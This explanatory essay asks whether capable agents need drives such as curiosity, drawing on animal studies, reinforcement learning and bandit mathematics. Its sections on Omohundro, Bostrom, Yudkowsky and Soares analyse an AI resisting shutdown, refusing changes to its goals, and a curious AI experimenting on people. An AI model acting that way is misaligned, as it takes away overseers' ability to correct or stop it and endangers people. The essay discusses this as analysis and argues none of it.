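# Do Capable Agents Need Curiosity, Boredom and Persistence?

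## What would it mean for a capable agent to need a drive?

People often explain their own behaviour and that of other animals by curiosity, boredom or persistence. A curious animal investigates things even when it expects no benefit. A bored one drops an activity that no longer offers anything new, and a persistent one keeps working on a hard task when it could switch to an easier one. Psychologists often attribute such behaviour to a drive, which here means a lasting motivation that makes an agent seek something for its own sake, whether or not it serves another goal at the time. An agent is any animal or machine that takes in information and chooses actions.

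Builders of artificial agents have also run into this behaviour, because a program that never tries anything new often learns badly. Must any sufficiently capable agent have drives like these, or could an agent built differently get the same results without them? People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "curiosity" and "necessary" in several senses. Separating those senses resolves some of the disagreement.

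### A raccoon, a program and a sealed box

Two biologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) gave captive raccoons a clear plastic puzzle box with a single marshmallow inside. The box had nine ways in, according to UBC's *Raccoons solve puzzles for the fun of it, new study finds* (2026). *The raccoon raiding your garbage bin might just be solving a puzzle* (Benson-Amram and Griebling, 2026) reports that the raccoons kept opening other doors within the same 20-minute trial, although they could see and feel that no marshmallow was left. The researchers had expected each animal to stop once it found the marshmallow.

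Suppose a planning program controls a warehouse robot. It works out the likely result of each available action and picks the one with the best expected result. Its job is to supply a fuse, and the robot is next to a sealed box that has a 60% chance of holding one. Sending the box unopened scores 10 points if the fuse is there and 0 if it isn't, for an average of 6. Fetching a fuse from the storeroom is certain to work but takes time, so it scores 7. Without looking in the box, the program can do no better than 7. If the robot opens the box first, it can send the box when the fuse is there and go to the storeroom when it isn't, for an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. Looking raises the expected score by 1.8, so the program opens the box whenever opening it loses fewer than 1.8 points. The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before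 it decides, minus what it loses by learning it.

Someone watching two agents inspect a box might call both of them curious. Nate Soares (2023), in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, distinguishes three things that the word can refer to.

"Curiosity" can refer to three things. The first is a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until an explanation turns up. Both the raccoon and the program show these behaviours. The second is an evolved drive that makes animals behave this way. The raccoon plausibly has such a drive, but the program only does arithmetic. The third is something people value for itself, as part of the fun of being alive.

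The evolved drive and the value both involve wanting something for its own sake, but what is wanted differs. The drive makes an animal want to find out what is behind a door. Someone who values curiosity wants it to be part of her life, and would refuse a pill that took it away even if the pill did no harm to her career or health. A person who can't stop reading celebrity gossip, and wishes she could, has the drive without valuing it. Nobody knows whether raccoons value anything in this reflective way. Soares drew the distinction to argue that an AI could need curious behaviour without coming to value curiosity as people do.

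We can use two more terms to distinguish behaviour from what produces it. A drive's functional role is what it does for an agent, regardless of the mechanism. Curiosity's functional role is to get useful information. An agent's architecture is how it is built and learns, including its memory, its training and whether it can be copied. The raccoon's curiosity and the robot's arithmetic have the same functional role in different architectures.

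### Rewards, exploration and goals

Much of the technical argument uses the language of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes actions more likely when a higher numerical reward follows them. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, connects this idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "Law of Effect", the principle that an action with satisfying results is more likely to be repeated. In the standard set-up, at each time step the agent senses the state of its surroundings and acts, and a component that Barto calls the critic returns a number, the reward signal. The agent gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, to collect as much reward as it can in the future.

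Later rewards usually count for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35 now. This matters for persistence because a long task may give no reward until its end. Many learning algorithms address this by predicting the reward still to come and treating a rise in the prediction as a reward. A good early move in backgammon can then earn credit long before the game ends.

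An intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes internally, for example for novelty or surprise, and adds to the reward for the task. If the engineers of the fuse robot gave its learning program half a point for every object it had never seen before, the robot would have a reason to open boxes that could not contain fuses. Rewarding novelty is one way to make an agent curious, but the reward is a number that shapes learning, while the drive is a motivation on which the agent acts. An agent that learned to explore under such a reward could keep exploring after the engineers removed it.

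Barto argues that intrinsic and extrinsic reward in animals lie on a continuum. He points out that an animal's critic is in its own nervous system, so every reward signal, including the one for food, arises inside the body. Eating contributes directly to survival and reproduction, while exploration and play contribute less directly and less reliably, through what the animal learns and later uses. On this view, it is unsurprising that evolution made exploration rewarding. Young animals that enjoyed exploring picked up skills that became useful later, without having to foresee that use.

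Exploration means acting to learn what is not yet known, and exploitation means acting on the best option known so far. Benson-Amram and Griebling illustrate the choice with a hungry person deciding between a favourite restaurant and a new one next door. If the new one is expensive, the favourite looks better. Their raccoons behaved similarly. As the locks got harder, they settled more quickly on one solution and returned to it.

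Independently of these distinctions, a goal can be instrumental, terminal or both. An agent wants something instrumentally when it wants it as a means to something else, and terminally when it wants it for its own sake. The program's interest in the box is entirely instrumental. A chemist may want to know a compound's structure both because it will help her make a drug and for its own sake.

### How the word "drive" came to cover curiosity

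In the middle of the twentieth century, "drive" had a much narrower meaning. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all behaviour goes back to a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. Each came from a bodily deficit, or "tissue need", and whatever reduced the deficit acted as a reward. Animals sought anything else only because they had learned to associate it with relief from a primary need. Psychologists call these learned rewards secondary.

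Researchers had good reason to posit some kind of inner state. In a 1971 experiment that Barto describes, hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter then tested them well fed, they ran more slowly straight away, before they could find the food less satisfying, so something inside them had changed how much they valued it.

Hull's list of drives did not account for some animal behaviour. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats crossed an electrified grid to reach a new one. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow and two colleagues let rhesus monkeys handle a complicated mechanical puzzle for many hours without rewarding them with food or water, and the monkeys learned to unlatch it without error. Harlow's group proposed a "manipulation drive" to explain this. Berlyne (1966) recalled in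 *Curiosity and Exploration* that psychologists had mostly ignored such behaviour until about fifteen years earlier, and that the first demonstrations of its strength had unsettled the theories of motivation of the time.

A follower of Hull could reply that the monkeys had learned to like puzzles because handling things had once led to food. Daniel Berlyne, who helped make curiosity a subject for experiment, thought this unlikely because young animals and children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to form the association. The reply also has trouble explaining why the chance to explore keeps motivating animals when no primary reward, such as food, accompanies it, since a secondary reward loses its force without that support. Both sides accepted that exploration is useful. They disagreed about whether the motivation to explore is inborn or each animal learns it, and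 the evidence favoured an inborn motivation.

Robert White objected in 1959 to simply adding curiosity to the list of drives. Exploring meets no need of the body's tissues, he argued, and interest in it fades gradually, without a moment of satisfaction comparable to a meal. A drive to explore also fits badly with the idea that reducing a drive rewards an animal. If fully reducing the drive to explore produces boredom, then boredom should be the reward for exploring, which is absurd. White instead proposed a general motivation to deal competently with the environment.

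Other psychologists explained boredom and curiosity with one mechanism. In 1957 William Dember and two colleagues placed rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes, which looked almost constant to a moving rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which made a changing pattern. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, but rats that first preferred the busier loop seldom switched. The researchers suggested that animals become bored with a level of complexity once they are used to it and then prefer something slightly more complex, but that much more complexity confuses or frightens them.

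By the time computer scientists took up the idea of a drive, it no longer involved a bodily deficit. *Knowledge and surprise*, a handout for an Oxford philosophy lecture, gives a current definition of curiosity as "the intrinsic desire to know", and notes that researchers have attributed it to primates, birds, rats, octopuses and perhaps even fruit flies. People mean this broader sense when they ask whether a machine would need curiosity. The history is evidence that some animals have a built-in motivation to explore, but it can't settle whether an agent with a different architecture must have one. For instance, a trained program can be copied, whereas no animal can copy its trained brain into its young.

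### Four claims inside the word "necessary"

"Capable agents need curiosity" can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

- Every capable agent must show the behaviour. An agent that did well across a wide range of tasks without ever seeking information would refute this. The obvious candidate is an agent that already has all the information it needs, so a good deal depends on how much knowledge a "capable" agent may start with.
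- Every capable agent must have the drive. This is a much stronger claim, and one counterexample is enough against it: a capable agent that explores when exploring pays and has no standing motivation to explore.
- Bounded learners must have the drive at some stage. A bounded agent has too little time, memory or knowledge to compute the best action. The fuse robot's program could work out the value of looking because somebody had supplied the probabilities and the scores. A newborn animal or an untrained network has no such figures, and may need something that makes it look anyway. It might lose the drive later and keep the behaviour.
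- Agents trained as ours are will usually get the drive. This is a claim about frequency, so a single exception does not refute it, and a change in training methods could make it true or false.

An argument for one of these claims is easily mistaken for an argument for another. For example, someone might show that no agent can succeed in an unfamiliar world without gathering information, which supports the claim about behaviour, and then conclude that the agent must be curious, which is the claim about the drive. Objections can be misapplied in the same way. A thought experiment about an ideal planner may refute the claim that every capable agent has the drive without refuting the claim that learners with limited means have to pass through a curious stage. One reader who replied to Soares raised this point, granting that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour but asking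 how it would become a superintelligence.

The same four readings apply to boredom and persistence. An agent may have to stop repeating a useless action without having anything like boredom, and it may have to finish long tasks without any attachment to finishing them.

### Telling a drive from a calculation

If a drive and a calculation can produce the same behaviour, we can't tell them apart by watching that behaviour in ordinary circumstances. The researchers call the raccoons' behaviour "information foraging" and suggest that the animals were learning about latches they might meet again. But as Griebling conceded in Scientific American's *Raccoons will solve puzzles just for fun*, "we can only measure their behavior". A raccoon would go on opening doors whether it had a drive to explore or had somehow worked out the future benefit.

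The two come apart when the information is useless. Offer the agent a piece of information that cannot affect any later choice, and charge a little for it. Suppose that the robot already holds a fuse worth the full 10 points, that nobody will ever ask it about the sealed box, and that opening the box costs 0.1. If the box holds a fuse, the best score is 10. If the box is empty, the best score is still 10. In general,

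*value of information = expected score of the best choice after looking − expected score of the best choice without looking − cost of looking*

and when the same choice is best whatever the agent finds, the first two terms cancel. What remains here is −0.1, so an agent that only calculates leaves the box shut. A curious agent may pay. Another reader of Soares described the ideal planner in these terms: it "places zero intrinsic value on information", and so would fail to act curious in places where an onlooker expected it to.

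Looking has to require the agent to give up a small amount of something it values. If it gives up nothing, a calculating agent is indifferent and might look by chance, and if it has to give up a lot, even a curious agent may decline, which would show only that its curiosity has a limit. The agent must also be able to know that the information is useless. That is hard to arrange with an animal, because an experimenter can't tell it that it will never see the box again.

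Habit is a more awkward complication. An agent that has found over the years that looking in boxes is usually useful may look in this one without calculating anything and without wanting the knowledge for its own sake. Repeating the offer helps distinguish habit from a drive. By analogy with secondary rewards, a habit that depends on its results should fade if looking never brings any further benefit, whereas a drive should persist as long as each box contains something new to learn.

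Even an agent that keeps giving up reward for useless information may have some motive other than curiosity. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons gave up food for lights that only signaled whether food was coming. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) explains their choice by an attraction to better-than-expected news. Giving up reward for useless information is therefore evidence that an agent isn't purely calculating the task reward, but further experiments are needed to show that it is motivated by a desire to know.

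Similar cases can test whether an agent's boredom or persistence is a drive or the result of calculation. Suppose an agent has a monotonous job that pays more than any alternative and will keep doing so, and there is nothing useful to learn elsewhere. An agent that only calculates will stay, but one that gets bored may leave. Now suppose a long task becomes worthless when it is nearly done. A calculating agent will drop it, but one with a drive to finish may carry on to the end.

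## Does the need to explore imply a need to be curious?

People who expect an advanced AI to be curious often reason from what curiosity is good for. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whatever an agent's goal is, it will usually do better if it knows more about its surroundings.
2. It can't tell in advance which discoveries will be useful, so it has to investigate some things without an obvious reason.
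3. Curiosity is what makes people and many other animals do this.
4. A capable AI will therefore be curious too.
5. Being curious, it will value discovery as people do, and may value people because there is so much to discover about them.

Most people agree that information is useful and that curiosity leads animals to gather it, but they disagree about whether this gives any reason to expect curiosity in a machine.

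### Goals that help with almost anything

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued early on, in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, is a chess-playing robot. Nobody has told the robot to protect itself, but it will try to stop people from switching it off because it cannot play chess while it is off. It will also want a better learning algorithm, because improving now raises its performance in every later game.

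Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, which is weaker than a motivation to seek something for its own sake. His robot protects itself only because doing so helps it play chess, and it would accept being switched off if that somehow led to more chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the word "drive" misleading for this reason. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pointed out that most people in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say that they have a drive to file one. He instead described some instrumental values as "convergent", meaning that they would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

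Curiosity is not on Omohundro's list, but Bostrom's includes something close to it. He argues that better reasoning leads to better decisions, so many kinds of agent would want to improve their own thinking, and that for similar reasons they would value many kinds of information. But he notes that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own, and that knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store. His example of an animal that stops needing intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

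The same paper gives a reason not to infer curiosity from the usefulness of information. Bostrom argues that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. An AI whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi might become an excellent physicist, but only because physics would help it build faster computers. Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the human traits that we can't assume a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would share. His account therefore supports the claim that capable agents will usually seek information, but not the claim that they will want it for its own sake.

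Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) rejects even the starting point, arguing that a program's goals have meaning only within the space it searches. A chess program searches through chess moves, and defending its off switch is not a chess move. This is a fair objection to Omohundro's example if his robot is an ordinary chess program that controls robotic arms. The objection is weaker against an agent that plans actions in the world, which is the kind people usually have in mind when they ask about general capability. But even that agent can only look for information about things it can represent.

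### Emotions as a by-product of limited time

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, gave a different argument for human-like states in machines. They described emotions as complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. For example, when something fulfils or violates one motive, even in the agent's imagination, it can disturb the processes that other motives started. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, also assumed a mind with many independent motives and limited resources for dealing with them.

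We can apply this account to curiosity. If the fuse robot has several motives, such as delivering fuses, keeping its battery charged and avoiding collisions, it might be planning a delivery when it hears a noise in a dark corridor. It doesn't have time to analyse every noise, so it needs a quick, rough mechanism to decide which ones should interrupt its planning. Such an interruption would look a bit like being startled. If the mechanism kept returning the robot's attention to the noise until the robot found an explanation, that would look a bit like curiosity.

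On this view, engineers could build an emotional robot without intending to. In a 1990 online discussion, someone suggested that emotions might emerge from the behaviours a system needs to survive in the real world. Sloman replied that he and Croucher had argued much the same.

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, took a different view of what robots should be like. He argued that a robot would need to know quite a lot about its own mental states to do ordinary tasks, and that its designers would want many, but not all, features of human consciousness. He thought they should leave out human-like emotions. He also thought the motivation we would want to design for robots would probably differ from human motivation much more than robot consciousness would differ from human consciousness.

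McCarthy was advising designers, whereas Sloman and Croucher were predicting what would happen in a certain kind of robot. Their claims conflict if emotion-like interruptions are unavoidable, because then designers can't leave them out. I think it is plausible that a robot with many motives and too little time would need some way to interrupt itself.

Such a mechanism is not a drive to find things out, though. It brings an unexplained noise to the robot's attention, and the robot can then investigate for the sake of its deliveries or its safety. A robot with such a drive would also look for noises to explain when nothing had interrupted it and nothing depended on the answer.

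Some participants in online debates about general AI, meaning AI that could learn almost any task, make the stronger claim that such a system would almost inevitably have curiosity and a motivation to gain control, which they call empowerment. A learner scores points fairly often in an Atari game, but in the real world it seldom gets feedback on how well it is doing. If it relied on rewards for its final task, it would therefore have almost nothing to learn from. Curiosity and the pursuit of control give it something to work on in the meantime, and what it gains is useful for nearly any later goal.

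This argument differs from Bostrom's. His agent looks for information because it is intelligent enough to see that information will help. The learner in the online argument can't see this yet, and its curiosity is supposed to get it to the point where it can. At most, then, the argument shows that bounded learners need curiosity at some stage. Some people who accept the argument concede that curiosity might fade once an agent can plan well.

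### Other ways to do the work of curiosity

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares argues that an agent can explore without having a drive to explore, and he compares curiosity with the instinct to survive. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that fetches coffee therefore has to stay out of the way of trucks, but it doesn't have to fear them. It can work out that a collision would stop it from delivering the coffee, and reject any plan that involves walking in front of a truck.

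Soares and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the point in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It. They say a superintelligence could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and go after it when the estimate is high enough. They think the argument for a curious AI overlooks this option and assumes that an AI must either take an emotional delight in discovery or have no interest in learning anything new. They agree that if those were the only options, a superintelligence without the delight would give it to itself, because otherwise it might miss some critical fact and die.

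The difficulty is that many useful discoveries look useless beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt. You have no reason to think it important, but you are curious, so you dig and find buried treasure. This example gives no probability of finding anything in the dirt, whereas the fuse robot example gave one for the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we feel odd patches deserve a look because evolution gave people instincts about which things tend to be worth investigating. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes us very curious, a discoloured patch of ground makes us slightly curious, and finding in the morning that our hand is still attached to our wrist doesn't make us curious at all. An AI could study past cases in which people investigated something for no clear reason and learned something valuable. It could then adopt a policy, such as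 always investigating squawks but digging up odd patches only when digging takes little effort, and revise the policy based on the results.

Suppose that 1 odd patch in 200 has turned out to hide something worth 100 points, and the rest nothing. Digging up a patch is worth 100/200 = 0.5 points on average. The AI should dig whenever it would lose fewer than 0.5 points by digging, even though it has no idea what it might find. Textbook calculations of the value of information usually add up the benefits of each possible answer, but an agent can also use a rough estimate of the average benefit for a whole class of mysteries.

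The essay also questions whether human curiosity is a good standard. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that lightning came from an angry Thor. Students who learn how lightning works are often bored by the mathematics, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor. Human curiosity is much older than science, and evolution has had little time to adjust it to science. An AI that learned which questions were worth answering could pursue some that people struggle to stay interested in.

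An AI like this could be capable without a curiosity drive. But its estimate for odd patches required a record of at least 200 of them, and somebody had to dig up those patches. An AI that can read about human experience starts with a large record of this kind. An agent that knows nothing about patches needs either a starting estimate from its designers or something else that gets it to dig the first few.

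Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts and desires of its own about information, rather than coldly calculating its value. They also concede that large language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. But they expect that such instincts would probably differ from human curiosity. One reader of Soares's earlier post thought that powerful AIs would have curiosity drives by default, unless developers made a big effort to avoid them. Another reader thought that curiosity emerges only under particular conditions, such as a lifespan long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of either view, because neither implies that a capable AI would value curiosity in the way people do.

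### Would an agent give itself a curiosity drive?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that already investigates the right things by calculation would not necessarily give itself a drive to be curious, even if it might enjoy curiosity as people do. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone offers to change it so that it pursues happiness. The AI correctly predicts that it would be happy after the change and would never want to go back. It still refuses, because it judges the offer by the number of cubes that would result, and it predicts that it would spend some resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes.

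They make the same point about curiosity by imagining a pill. People open car doors to get into their cars, and it would be strange to want a pill that made opening car doors delightful. It wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and it might make them worse if they stood in the car park opening and closing the door. They argue that a pill for curiosity would look much the same to an AI that already seeks useful information.

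The comparison assumes that the agent already explores enough. Someone who kept forgetting to open the car door might benefit from the pill, and an agent that regularly underestimated the value of exploring might likewise benefit from curiosity. But once it noticed its mistake, it could correct its estimates without acquiring a new desire. If it found that 1 patch in 100 hid something, it would start digging whenever the penalty for digging was below 1 point. An agent with too little time for such calculations could follow a simple rule, such as looking into every tenth oddity, and drop the rule when it stopped being useful.

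An agent sometimes has reason to take on a new final goal. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child. They may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now. He also describes an agent that can't get others to trust it, which might adopt the final goal of honouring its commitments and let potential partners verify that it has done so. A calculating AI could have a reason to become curious if, for example, its trading partners would deal only with curious agents. That reason would come from the partners' preferences, not from any need for information. An agent that explores well without curiosity normally has no reason to add it.

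### Would a curious agent remove its curiosity?

An AI that started out curious is harder to predict, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it might well replace its curiosity with a calculation of which information it can use, because a curiosity drive can lead an agent to spend its time on useless puzzle games. Using finite resources efficiently lets an agent get more of whatever it wants, so they don't need to assume that AIs value efficiency for its own sake.

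The titanium cubes suggest the opposite. The cube-making AI refuses to change its goals because it expects the change to result in fewer cubes. Similarly, an AI that values discovery for its own sake should refuse to give up its curiosity if it expects to make fewer discoveries afterwards. Omohundro argues that AIs will generally protect their goals, because an agent that switched to new goals would stop working towards its current ones. Bostrom thinks that, for software agents, keeping the same goals is in one sense even more important than survival, because an agent that can make exact copies of itself may not mind losing one if the others have the same goals.

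Whether calculation is more efficient depends on what the agent is trying to get. Suppose the fuse robot delivers 90 fuses and makes 10 discoveries a month when it is driven by curiosity, but would deliver 96 fuses and make 4 discoveries if it relied on calculation. The fuse totals include any fuses that the discoveries helped it find. The table shows how the choice between the two depends on how much the robot values a discovery for its own sake.

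| Value of a discovery, in fuses | Score with curiosity | Score with calculation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 96 | replace curiosity |
| 0.5 | 95 | 98 | replace curiosity |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | either |
| 2 | 110 | 104 | keep curiosity |

If the robot cares only about fuses, it should get rid of its curiosity, which leaves it with six fewer fuses a month. If it values a discovery as much as two fuses, it should keep its curiosity, and playing a puzzle game it enjoys is no longer a waste of time. If it values a discovery at half a fuse, its curiosity makes it explore more than it would choose to on reflection. It would then do better to get rid of its curiosity but still give discoveries a little weight in its plans.

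Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might keep its curiosity. They distinguish the basic drive from the mental machinery that endorses it, and they expect pressure towards efficiency only where an AI doesn't "otherwise prefer" to pursue information in an emotional way. An AI could have a curious impulse that it doesn't endorse, much as someone can wish they cared less about celebrity gossip, and it would then have good reason to remove the impulse. If it endorsed its curiosity, it would have reason to protect it.

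We don't know which kind of curiosity training would produce, and the AI itself might not know either. Omohundro expects that engineers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in its algorithms. Before such a system modifies itself, it has reason to work out exactly what its goals are. If it found that it tended to investigate oddities, it would have to decide whether that was one of its goals or only a means to them. Its past behaviour might fit both interpretations, and whether it stayed curious would depend on which one it adopted.

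An AI could become more rational without losing its curiosity. Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will try to remove their own irrationalities. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore wastes time and energy going round in circles. Wanting knowledge for its own sake is not circular. The fuse robot can rank every combination of fuses and discoveries consistently, as the table does, and still prefer the combination with more discoveries. A warehouse owner who wanted only fuses might replace the robot with a less curious model, but the robot would have no reason of its own to agree.

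Bostrom and Omohundro both allow exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals. For example, an agent may discard part of its goals if storing or processing that part takes more resources than it is worth. An AI might therefore drop a curiosity so weak that it hardly ever affected a decision. But in most cases, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have good reason to keep valuing it.

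### Would a curious AI want to keep people around?

Some people find the idea of a curious AI reassuring. According to Soares, they often ask whether it would want to keep humans around, since there is so much about humanity to be curious about. He and Yudkowsky also describe a broader version of this hope, in which a superintelligence inevitably values novelty and the creative spirit, and so wants to create a golden age of innovation and variety. They have often seen people use such arguments to justify rushing ahead with superintelligence.

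An AI that was interested in people only as a means to something else would offer little security. Bostrom warns against relying on instrumental values to keep an AI safe, because an agent that cooperates to serve its other goals may stop when circumstances change. For instance, an AI that studied people only to predict their behavior would have no reason to continue once its predictions were good enough.

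Soares argues that even if the AI valued discovery for its own sake and continued to do so, keeping humans around would not be the most effective or efficient way to satisfy its curiosity. People would have to compete with everything else the AI could find interesting. For example, Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells, produces endlessly complicated patterns that an AI could study forever without any people. Keeping billions of people alive also takes land and energy that the AI could use for other investigations.

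Building an AI that found people more interesting than anything else might not solve this problem, because being interested in someone is different from caring about their welfare. The psychologists who put an electrified grid between rats and an unfamiliar space were curious about rats, and Harlow's group learned a great deal from captive monkeys. An AI with a similar interest in people might run experiments on them that they would never agree to.

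The best argument for expecting a curious AI to preserve people is probably that extinction is irreversible. An AI that didn't know what it would later want to find out would have some reason not to destroy a subject it could never recreate. But it might be satisfied with detailed records and a small captive population, and curiosity alone would then give it no reason to let everyone else live.

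## Must every competent agent explore?

The claim that every capable agent must explore is only about behaviour. Mathematicians have studied it in a much simpler setting than a warehouse, where an agent repeatedly chooses between levers.

### One pull of an unknown lever

Suppose an agent has N pulls to divide between two levers. It knows that the first pays 0.6 every time. The second either always pays 0.2 or always pays 0.9, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The second lever's expected payment is 0.55, so an agent that thought only about its next pull would never choose it.

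Now suppose the agent tries the second lever once. Half the time the lever pays 0.9, and the agent keeps pulling it for a total of 0.9N. The other half of the time it pays 0.2, and the agent goes back to the first lever for the remaining N − 1 pulls, which gives a total of 0.2 + 0.6(N − 1), or 0.6N − 0.4. The expected total is therefore

*½ × 0.9N + ½ × (0.6N − 0.4) = 0.75N − 0.2.*

An agent that never tries the second lever gets 0.6N.

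| Pulls | Never try the second lever | Try it once, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 60 | 74.8 |

With a single pull, exploring loses 0.05 on average, because the agent has no later pull on which to use what it learned. With two or more pulls, exploring raises the agent's average reward. An agent with k pulls left gains 0.15k − 0.2 on average by trying the second lever, so it does better to explore early, since each pull it waits reduces the gain.

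The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this kind of choice around 1960, in work on controlling systems whose properties the controller doesn't fully know. He called it dual control. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) explains that a controller's action changes both the system and how well the controller can estimate what it can't observe. According to *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), Feldbaum showed that the best decision may therefore give up some immediate performance for information that improves later decisions. An agent that accepts an average of 0.55 when 0.6 is available makes this trade.

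To find the best action exactly, an agent can treat its own beliefs as part of its situation. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard way to do this, in which the agent plans how each action will change both its surroundings and its beliefs about how those surroundings work. The agent with two levers has only three possible beliefs about the second one: that it pays 0.2, that it pays 0.9, or that the two are equally likely. If both levers instead paid 1 or 0 at random, the agent could have any of 176,851 records of successes and failures after 100 pulls. With ten levers, there would be more than 10²¹ possible records. Exact dual control is therefore practical only for small problems.

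Some problems have a shortcut, which the statistician John Gittins worked out in the 1970s. *The Gittins Index* (2025) sums up the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. Suppose the agent will go on pulling levers for ever, but each pull counts for only 0.9 times as much as the one before. A fixed payment of g per pull is then worth 10g in total. If the agent tries the second lever first, half the time it gets 0.9 for ever, worth 9. The other half it gets 0.2 once and then takes the fixed payment, worth 0.2 + 9g. The two plans are equally good when

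*10g = ½ × 9 + ½ × (0.2 + 9g),*

which gives g = 0.84. This is the second lever's Gittins index. It is far above the lever's average payment of 0.55 because the agent can keep the lever if it turns out to be good and drop it if it doesn't. The first lever's index is just 0.6, so the agent should try the second. If the future counted for nothing, the second lever's index would be 0.55 and the agent should leave it alone.

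The index saves so much work because the agent can score each lever from that lever's record alone, then pull the one with the highest score. This is optimal only for a special class of problems, which the bandit researcher Tor Lattimore has called the "miraculous case". For most other problems, nobody can compute the best policy in a reasonable time. A competent agent will therefore usually have to follow a rule that is good but not optimal, which raises the question of how much any good rule must explore.

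### The least exploring that a good rule can do

Researchers call the general problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Each lever, or arm, pays out a random amount with an unknown average. Researchers measure a rule for choosing levers by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns on average than always pulling the best lever would.

The simplest rule without deliberate exploration is the greedy one, which tries every lever once and then always pulls the lever with the highest average so far. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give the classic example of how it fails. If the best lever gives 0 on its first pull and another gives 1, the greedy agent never returns to the best lever, because the other lever's average stays above 0. With two levers that have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, this happens in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs. In those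 runs, the agent permanently averages 0.1 fewer successes per pull than it would with the best lever.

Testing every lever more often at the start makes such bad luck rarer but doesn't rule it out. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of test pulls followed by greedy choices, there is a set of levers on which the agent's regret grows in proportion to its total number of pulls.

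Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how often a good rule must try the worse levers. They assumed that each lever's results are independent and come from a fixed distribution of a known type, such as successes and failures with an unknown success rate. They also required the rule to do well on every problem in the class, meaning that its regret must grow more slowly than any positive power of the number of pulls, T. Without this condition, no minimum amount of exploration could be proved, because a rule that always pulls the left-hand lever never explores and is still perfect whenever that lever is best.

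Lai and Robbins proved that, as T grows, any rule that meets these conditions must try each worse lever at least about

*ln T ÷ KL*

times on average. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from the worse lever show that it isn't as good as the best one. Suppose the success rates are 0.5 and 0.6. When the worse lever fails, that result is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as likely as it would be from a lever with a rate of 0.6. When it succeeds, the result is only 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 times as likely. The divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios:

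*0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.*

Dividing 1 by 0.0204 gives 49, so the agent must try the worse lever about 49 ln T times. Over 10,000 pulls, that means about 450 tries and a loss of about 45 successes. If the worse lever succeeded only 10% of the time, about 17 tries would be enough, because the difference between the levers would be easier to detect.

The logarithm comes from how sure the agent has to be. After 450 tries of the worse lever, the evidence against it being as good as the other is typically about 10,000 to 1. If the agent stopped exploring at 100 to 1, it would wrongly give up on the best lever in something like 1% of runs and lose reward on every later pull in those runs, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. To prevent this, its chance of error has to shrink roughly as fast as T grows. The agent therefore never finishes exploring, but it explores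 less and less often. The second 10,000 pulls require only about 34 more tries of the worse lever.

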